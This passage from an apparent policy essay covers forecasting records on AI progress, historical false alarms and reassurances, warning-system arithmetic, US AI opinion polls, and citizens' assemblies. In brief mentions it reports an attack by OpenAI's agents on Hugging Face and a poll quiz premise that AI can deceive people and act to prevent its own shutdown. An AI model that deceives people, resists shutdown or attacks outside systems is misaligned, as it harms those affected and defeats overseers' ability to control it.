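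Forecasts of AI progress have erred in the other direction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this result and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

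Earlier contests had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI researchers and superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. In a later survey of the expert panel, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems on a difficult coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

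People who expect rapid progress have done better, though not on everything. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions by 421 people, most of whom expected AI to overtake humans at all work within 15 years and feared it might go very badly. Their median forecast for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. They underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test (62%, against a result of 82%) and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion, against $30.4 billion). They overestimated the score on a test of fixing software (88%, against 80.9%) and the share of Americans who thought technology was the country's most important problem, which they put at three times the actual figure. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports that some of the group's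 staff, who expect fast progress, overestimated scores on two of the tests.

Both groups in the tournament were also too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts working in their own fields. The typical member of each group did not beat a simple rule that trends would continue, although taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts on extinction, because domain experts had done worse in past research. These results give that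 view little support.

### What knowledge of AI progress can and cannot show

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record on AI milestones is evidence about later milestones, because such milestones are neither unique nor very rare. But a forecaster may predict a test score correctly without knowing what the score means for the world. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters put the chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040 at 96%. The question defined intelligence by performance in university exams, which is weak evidence of whether a machine could do someone's job.

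A forecast of catastrophe also depends on judgments about what capable AI systems would do and how well people would respond. If superforecasters expect too little of AI, their estimates of extinction may also be too low, but this explains only part of the gap between them and the experts. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply or would have changed the world about as profoundly. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' estimate was lower than the one the experts had given without it.

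The most and least accurate forecasters on the tournament's resolved questions did not differ noticeably in their views on existential risk, so a government can't yet use these records to choose between the estimates of 2% and 12%. The records give better support to a weaker conclusion, that AI may improve faster than a typical adviser expects, and a government can plan for that.

More questions from the tournament and the adversarial collaboration will resolve in 2030, including whether AI has shown the dangerous abilities that the sceptics said would change their minds. The answers will show which side better understood the AI of that year. The institute has left open how much that should count in judging forecasts about 2100, since a group could be right about what AI systems can do and still be wrong about whether people can keep them under control.

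## What past false alarms and false reassurances did to policy

Governments have often had to act on a forecast before anyone could tell whether it was right. American officials acted on warnings of a flu pandemic in 1976 and of widespread computer failures in the late 1990s. In the other two cases here, officials offered reassurance. British ministers said a cattle disease did not threaten people, and American nuclear regulators said reactor accidents were extremely unlikely.

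### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, died of influenza. His virus was a type that normally infects pigs, and it resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Twelve other soldiers had fallen ill with it, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught it. Few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity. But investigators found no similar outbreak anywhere else.

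*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) uses files and interviews to reconstruct what the government did next. On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency responsible for infectious diseases. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody stated a figure. One member, Russell Alexander, asked when they should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but he got no answer.

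Officials then described the danger in stronger and stronger terms. Within three days the CDC's director, David Sencer, called a pandemic a "strong possibility" in a memo and recommended vaccinating 213 million people in three months. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans". President Gerald Ford was told that the probability of a pandemic was unknown. On 24 March he met a group of scientists and asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. One person there later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, and Congress provided $135 million.

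Vaccination began in October, after Congress had protected the manufacturers against lawsuits. Clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, but the pandemic never came. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, in vaccinated people. Early monitoring suggested that it was about seven times as common in vaccinated people as in others, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. The absolute risk was small. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts it at about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and a new health secretary dismissed Sencer two months later.

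Sencer and Donald Millar, who had managed the programme, still defended it thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argued that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, and that the programme cost very little compared with a pandemic. They also wrote that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff had raised it. But Sencer's own memo had linked the new virus to that pandemic and given its death toll, and the memo is better evidence than a later recollection.

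A rough calculation supports part of their defence. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of dying from the side effect at about one in two million, which would mean about 107 deaths if the whole country had been vaccinated. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and the vaccine would have halved that number. On average, vaccinating everyone would then have prevented more deaths than it caused if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.4%, and even the more doubtful experts had estimated that chance at 2%.

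The government could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited for a second outbreak before using it. Sencer's staff had rejected this because the vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus faster than that. That worry was reasonable in March, but by October nobody had found another outbreak, and the chance of a pandemic may well have fallen below 0.4%. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have answered Alexander's question at the start by stating what evidence would make them change course.

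Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that people would accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new. This had already begun in Congress, where members of one Senate subcommittee scoffed at a later flu programme because it came from "the same folks who brought us swine flu". The effect on the general public seemed small, though Neustadt and Fineberg admitted that nobody had good information about it.

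### Mad cow disease in Britain

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in late 1986. It spread through feed made from the remains of infected animals, and the government banned this feed in 1988. In 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. That year the government also banned brain, spinal cord and other risky parts of cattle from human food as a precaution. Throughout this time ministers and officials told the public that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras.

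In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE. The European Union banned exports of British beef. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000, by which time more than 80 people had died or were dying of it.

Phillips concluded that the government had not lied, because it believed what it told people. Officials saw a possible risk to humans, but "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", according to a passage quoted in The Independent. They also kept their worries private. The agriculture minister of the day told Parliament that civil servants had raised a possible link with human health as early as February 1988 and that the public had not heard about it (Hansard, 2001).

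The reassurances also weakened the precautions, because people who believe a rule guards against an imaginary danger have little reason to follow it carefully. Phillips found that nobody had told the people enforcing the ban on risky parts that human lives might depend on it. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat.

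Relying on experts didn't prevent any of this. Ministers cited Southwood's provisional opinion as if it were a scientific finding, and usually left out his warning. Just Food reported that the Phillips inquiry criticised the slow appointment of expert committees for delaying action in the early years. The inquiry also found that advisers had repeatedly softened their assessments to avoid alarming people.

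The danger from BSE was real, but its size remained uncertain long after the government admitted it. In 2000 the epidemiologist Azra Ghani and her colleagues calculated in *Nature* that the deaths so far were consistent with a final toll between 63 and 136,000. The British total eventually reached 178. Someone who predicted in 1996 that 100,000 people would die would have overestimated the toll by a factor of more than 500, but would have been right that BSE could infect people, which ministers had ruled out.

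### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s nobody had a good estimate of how likely a serious reactor accident was. The US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, to calculate one. His team listed the ways a reactor's parts could fail, estimated the probability of each chain of failures, and added the probabilities. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, wondered in 1972 whether they dared attempt the calculation before they knew how to do it.

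In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over as regulator, published its *Reactor Safety Study* with great confidence. It announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

Critics objected, and in 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised its method but found that it greatly understated the uncertainty. One reason was that a single event can disable several parts at once. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each of which fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in a million times. But if a flood disables both pumps once in 10,000 times,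 the risk of losing both is about a hundred times higher. Lewis said in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group did not know whether the study had overstated or understated the risk of an accident. Even Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which argued that the study had probably overstated the risk by a factor of 12, accepted that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

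In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and no longer regarded the overall estimate of risk as reliable, according to a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and the presidential commission under John Kemeny expected the health effects to be too small to detect.

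Rasmussen's team had estimated the chance of a core melting at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 400 years, so if the estimate was right, there was only about a 2% chance that a core would have melted by then. This suggests that the estimate was too low, but a single accident cannot show by how much. However, according to the NRC's history of the study, Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of accidents, and Three Mile Island revived interest in their work. The officials who had used the study to reassure the public had paid more attention to its overall estimate of the risk than to its list of what might go wrong.

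Kemeny's commission also found that the industry had received a warning before the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling too early, though without serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, urged the company to send its customers new instructions, but it had not done so when the accident happened.

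### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. Forecasts for the end of 1999 ranged from a nuisance to a disaster. In 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, did not know whether to expect a bump in the road or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. The committee's early 1999 report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, called the problem a "worldwide collective crisis". But the committee also thought that talk of the death of civilisation was greatly exaggerated, according to Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*.

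No single body decided how to respond to the Y2K bug. Companies and governments checked and repaired their own systems, which the US Commerce Department estimated cost about $100 billion in the US alone. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though the Pentagon temporarily lost data from some spy satellites. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

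The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which had helped governments share information, also described the outcome as a success. Many other people concluded that the experts had invented a crisis and charged for solving it. Both sides would have expected a quiet New Year.

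One way to tell a success from a false alarm is to look at people who ignored the warning. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that many small businesses, American schools and countries such as Italy had done much less to prepare and still had few problems. This is good evidence that some of the money was wasted, but weaker evidence that all of it was, because people who did nothing still benefited from repairs by software companies and banks. Bennett also thought the failures were undercounted, and told the Senate that many people abroad were too embarrassed to report theirs (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Most likely, the fault was real and the most expensive repairs went further than necessary.

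### What alarm can cost

The Senate disbanded Bennett's committee as soon as its work was over, but emergency measures often last much longer. In 1973 another Senate committee found that four presidential declarations of emergency were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Together they gave the president special powers under some 470 provisions of federal law. Congress responded in 1976 by requiring presidents to renew emergencies every year, but emergencies have continued to accumulate. Successive presidents renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than forty years. Officials seldom suffer for renewing an emergency, but they take the blame if they end one and the danger returns. Powers over AI companies could last in the same way, and so could the surveillance that Nick Bostrom imagined as a remedy for very dangerous inventions.

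Alarm can also lead people to build the thing they fear. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, and fear of a German bomb drove the American project to build one. By 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war. American investigators learned this in late 1944, but the project continued, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience. The evidence in 1939 supported Einstein's fear, but his warning was a false alarm, and it led to the weapons that Robert Dahl later argued were slipping out of democratic control.

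Similarly, in May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity probably could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI later that year. Rivals also hear warnings about how powerful a dangerous technology is, so a warning without a plan for restraining everyone may speed up a race to develop it.

Costly measures and lost credibility are more familiar risks. In the swine flu case, both arose largely because the government committed to the whole programme at once. If Ford had announced that the government was making a vaccine but would use it only after a second outbreak, he could have ended the programme in the autumn without seeming to have been wrong.

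### What reassurance can cost

The worst effects of complacency come from what people stop doing. In the first half of 1987, according to Phillips, officials restricted what information about BSE was released, which made it harder for vets outside the government to recognise and report cases. At Three Mile Island, operators had no instructions for a failure that engineers had already seen. Kemeny's commission thought that years without harm to the public had turned the belief that reactors were safe into a conviction. People with that conviction see little need to look for problems, and anyone who does find one has trouble getting them to listen.

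Secrecy adds to the damage once it is discovered. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, reports in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* that the Atomic Energy Commission withheld an earlier study of reactor accidents until it was leaked in 1973. Readers of the confident 1975 announcement therefore had reason to doubt it before Lewis began his review.

When a government loses the public's trust, people also doubt its correct advice. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. There was no link, and the British government rightly insisted that the vaccine was safe. But it had said the same about beef, and opponents of the vaccine reminded people of this. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Newspaper coverage of Wakefield's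 claims probably explains much of the fall, so it is unclear how much distrust from BSE contributed. The government had already conceded that it needed a more credible adviser on food, and in 2000 it set up the Food Standards Agency, separate from the ministry that looked after farmers' interests.

### Whether people stop listening after false alarms

Officials often justify reassurance by saying that people who hear too many false alarms will ignore the real one. Tornadoes offer a good test of this claim because American forecasters issue thousands of warnings and about three in four are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, adjusting for differences such as storm strength and the number of people living in the storm's path. Where the recent share of false alarms was one standard deviation (a typical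 amount of variation between places) higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

By contrast, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) later surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found little sign that false alarms made people ignore warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to report taking shelter, and most overestimated the warnings' accuracy. The surveys relied on what people said they did, while Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which are harder to misreport but show only indirectly whether people ignored a warning. Together, the two studies suggest that false alarms can do some harm, but fall far short of destroying trust in warnings.

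Neither study covers warnings of a rare catastrophe. Someone in Oklahoma may hear several tornado warnings a year and learn from the ones that come true. People who have heard only two or three warnings about a new technology have little experience to learn from, so each mistake may influence them more.

### Why it can pay to heed warnings that are mostly wrong

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and a warning system catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, it correctly flags 18, misses two dangerous ones, and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of its 116 warnings, or about 16%, are correct.

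Most warnings are false alarms even though the system is fairly accurate, because safe technologies are so much more common that the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers the dangerous ones correctly flagged. A warning still raises the chance that a technology is dangerous from 2% to 16%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 0.2%.

Suppose each restriction costs $25 billion and halves a loss of $1,000 billion, as in the earlier example with a 5% threshold. If every dangerous technology causes that loss, the totals are:

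| Policy | Cost of restrictions | Losses from disasters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict nothing | $0 | $20,000 billion | $20,000 billion |
| Restrict the 116 with warnings | $2,900 billion | $11,000 billion | $13,900 billion |
| Restrict all 1,000 | $25,000 billion | $10,000 billion | $35,000 billion |

Heeding the warnings saves about $6 trillion compared with ignoring them, even though five in six are wrong. Restricting everything is worse than doing nothing. These results depend on what each response costs. If a restriction cost $100 billion, the break-even probability would rise to 20%. Only about 17% of the warnings are right, so they would no longer be worth heeding.

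A cheap second test would help in that case. If it was as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous technologies and about 10 of the 98 safe ones, so 62% of the second warnings would be right. A second test that relied on the same assumptions as the first would help much less.

The public sees these warnings one at a time. If they arrive in random order, there is about a 42% chance that the first five will all be false. People who then stopped listening would abandon a system worth trillions of dollars. Forecasters can reduce the risk that people stop listening by explaining beforehand that most warnings will be wrong and why they are still useful.

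### How far these cases apply to AI

AI has already had a small false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating program, because it feared that people would use it to deceive others. It released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have mocked the decision ever since, but it did little harm and was easy to reverse, unlike President Ford's commitment in March 1976 to vaccinate the country against swine flu.

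Swine flu experts had the record of three twentieth-century pandemics, and computer engineers could set a clock forward to see whether a program failed. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record or test. The Reactor Safety Study is a closer comparison, because it estimated the risk of an accident that had not yet happened. Its overall figure was unreliable, but its list of likely causes was useful. If forecasts of AI catastrophe are similar, governments may learn more by asking forecasters what could go wrong than by asking how likely it is.

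The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 may turn out to resemble the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, an early failure that did limited damage and revealed a weakness. The comparison holds only if a bigger accident follows, and nobody knows whether one will. But it suggests asking, after any such incident, whether every company running similar systems has received the details and acted on them.

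These four cases are famous because they went badly or looked foolish afterwards, so they can't show how often warnings or reassurances are mistaken. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to count false alarms more systematically in a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms and judged that only four really were, including the swine flu programme. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still arguing about it. Their count depends on a strict definition of a false alarm, and it leaves out inventions that people abandoned without learning whether they were safe.

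Knowing the outcome also makes a decision look easier than it was. If swine flu had returned in the autumn of 1976, Ford's critics would probably have asked why he hadn't started sooner, and Alexander's question might look like dithering.

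## What citizens want and how well they judge

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes public support a condition for lifting its proposed ban. The case for democratic control is stronger if ordinary people judge technical evidence reasonably well. Polls can show what people want before they have studied a subject, but to learn how people judge evidence, researchers have to watch them hear witnesses, ask questions and argue.

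### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March and reported the results in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Of these citizens, 65% said the government had done too little, 26% said about the right amount, and 8% said too much. Most Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said too little, and so did 43% of even the few people who expected AI to be very good for the country.

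The centre interviewed most of the same people again in June and July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new figure as 68%, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to building data centres nearby grew much more, from 49% to 61%. Individuals also changed their minds more than the totals suggest. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean the answers lined up perfectly.

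Other pollsters asked about the speed of development. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls:

| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow development | 55% |
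| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the systems' safety | 77% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

In an October poll for ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 33% saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. "High" may mean 2% to one person and 50% to another, so this answer is not directly comparable with the experts' estimates. The public also doesn't always expect worse outcomes than experts do, as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey showed for smaller disasters.

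### How wording and sponsors change the answers

The CBS and Quinnipiac results are 22 points apart, although the polls ended only nine days apart. Sampling error would normally explain a difference of about 4 points. The wording probably mattered more than news in the days between, which may have frightened some people. Quinnipiac offered the options of stopping or slowing down to allow time to evaluate safety, while CBS asked only about speed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted to stop altogether, compared with 12% in CBS's.

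A question's wording can also make one answer hard to refuse. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll in which 77% of adults wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", but few people want a company to get something wrong the first time. Results depend, too, on whether pollsters record people who have no settled view. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) counts 16% as not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds offered.

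The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, showed how much depends on the alternative. In June it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people had chosen to join. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports three choices between pairs of policies:

- Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- They preferred mandatory standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%.
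- They preferred that ban, which would last until research proved such systems safe, to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

A campaigner could quote the 63% as support for a ban, and an AI company the 66% as opposition to one. Mandatory standards beat both alternatives, and the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, thought a group should choose the option that beats each of the others. But the institute described the standards as preventing AI from making biological weapons or escaping human control, which few people would oppose. Across eight versions of a question about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%, so the wording changed the size of the majority but never eliminated it.

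A sponsor can also influence respondents through what it tells them before they answer. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% thought companies should never develop superhuman AI, or should do so only after confirming that people could control it. Respondents had first read that supporters expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought AI could go from expert to superhuman ability within weeks or months.

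In the same survey, 79% of those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can do called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. This may not mean that people who know more about AI worry more, because the quiz counted it as correct to say that AI could already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who thought AI was dangerous would tend to give those answers, and would score higher for that reason alone.

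The issue may be turning partisan, as Dan Kahan's research on cultural cognition would predict. In a YouGov poll from the end of May, *More expect artificial intelligence AI affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By October the figures were 82% and 59%. The October poll sampled only registered voters, which may explain part of the change.

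### Whom people would trust to decide

Americans agree much less about who should oversee AI. Fox News found voters split among the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with only 11% choosing the president. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they could trust neither party to handle AI well (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

When the Future of Life Institute's survey also offered scientific bodies as options, respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations highest, with technology companies fourth. People who scored lowest on the quiz put the companies first. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry. These answers suggest that many people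 would delegate authority to experts, but do not show that they would give up the power to take it back.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose some arrangement chose either a partnership between countries or one between government and companies, although 72% of respondents had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. Each extra point in people's rating of the importance of monitoring AI was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a partnership between countries over "none of the above".

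Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. Respondents who chose it may equally distrust everyone on the list, which the AP-NORC result makes plausible. The question was also about who should run the systems, not who should have the power to stop them.

Support for AI oversight extends beyond the United States, but people elsewhere also disagree about whom to trust with it. In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China, so an American regulator could not assume that the rest of the world would accept its authority. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 50% of Americans. When the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in Britain in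 late 2024, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that risked serious harm.

### What a majority in a poll authorises

A poll can measure legitimacy only in Max Weber's descriptive sense, which is whether people believe an authority is legitimate. The American polls give politicians good grounds to say that voters would accept more regulation, and they are evidence against a company's claim that the public is content with the present pace.

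Polls are a poor basis for any particular law, because respondents don't have to reconcile their wishes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI companies to slow down but also want the United States to develop AI faster than China. A legislature would have to decide which matters more if it couldn't have both. It would also have to hear from the people the law would hurt and answer to voters afterwards, which poll respondents don't have to do.

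The Statement on Superintelligence requires public support before its proposed ban can end. If pollsters measured that support, a change of wording could move the result by 20 points, so whoever wrote the question could affect when the ban ended. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks polls give only a broad indication of how people might judge different proposals. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), he interviewed Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, about asking citizens to study the subject before they answer.

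### Cambridge, 1976

In the summer of 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different species. The mayor feared a plague, and newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein bugs". Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes scientists campaigning on both sides, some in farmers' markets.

The city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members included a public health nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. None of them worked on recombinant DNA. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held off on the riskier experiments while the board met. For months the members questioned scientists for and against the research, and at one session the two sides argued their cases as if before a jury. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the work under the new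 federal safety rules, with some extra local safeguards. The city council made the recommendations law the following month.

The board's safeguards closely resembled those that scientists had proposed at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. This contradicts the idea that frightened citizens will ban whatever they don't understand, and it suggests that lay people can follow a technical dispute. But it doesn't show whether they would notice if most of the experts were wrong. Also, city officials had picked the board's members, who did not represent the whole population of a city full of universities.

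Observer credits the clear rules with making Cambridge a centre of the biotechnology industry. Harvard and MIT are a more obvious explanation, though the rules evidently didn't drive the industry away.

### GM Nation, 2003

In the summer of 2003, before Britain decided whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially, an independent board ran a national debate called GM Nation. The debate included about 675 public meetings, and some 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half of the respondents did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances, and 86% did not want to eat GM food.

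The debate's results greatly overstated opposition to GM food, because people who felt strongly were the most likely to come to a meeting or fill in a form. A separate University of East Anglia survey of about 1,400 people found that only 36% opposed GM food and that slightly more neither supported nor opposed it.

The organisers had foreseen this problem, so they also recruited 77 people who had taken no active part in the controversy. They discussed GM crops in small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject, and met again. They came to see more possible benefits, for example in medicine and in poor countries. But they also became more worried about the risks, although some scientists had hoped that better information would reassure people.

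The debate ended before the government published the results of its main trials of GM crops on farms, so participants could not discuss them. In March 2004 ministers decided there was no scientific case for a general ban and approved one type of GM maize on strict conditions. Its developer, Bayer, then withdrew it because the conditions made it uneconomic, so opponents got the outcome they wanted even though the government had not accepted their verdict.

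### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly avoids much of GM Nation's problem because organisers choose the members by lot and try to match the population in age, sex, education and region. People can still refuse the invitation, so the members may be unusually interested in politics.

Ireland held the best-known successful citizens' assembly. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 citizens heard evidence about the country's ban on abortion, and 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason. In a referendum the next year, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution. The assembly judged well what the public would accept after a full debate, but the issue was mainly moral, so it is weaker evidence of how citizens handle disputed probabilities.

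A deliberative poll uses a larger sample and measures opinions before and after the discussion. In October 2023 Meta paid for one about AI that a Stanford University laboratory helped design. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read balanced briefings, met online in small groups and questioned experts. Afterwards they were somewhat more likely to think AI had a positive effect. Most accepted chatbots that imitate people or remember past conversations, as long as users know. Meta said the results would inform its work, but it had no obligation to follow them. The participants considered how chatbots should behave, but not whether anyone should build more powerful systems.

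Canada has held assemblies on digital regulation more broadly. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* records that the assemblies recommended a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and more openness about decisions made by algorithms. A government bill in 2024 would have created a similar regulator and ombudsperson, but it lapsed in January 2025. Other advisers had made similar suggestions, so it is unclear how much the assemblies contributed to the bill.

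These exercises show that citizens will work through difficult material and change their minds, sometimes in favour of a technology and sometimes against it. None of the exercises could test whether people's estimates of a danger became more accurate.

### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

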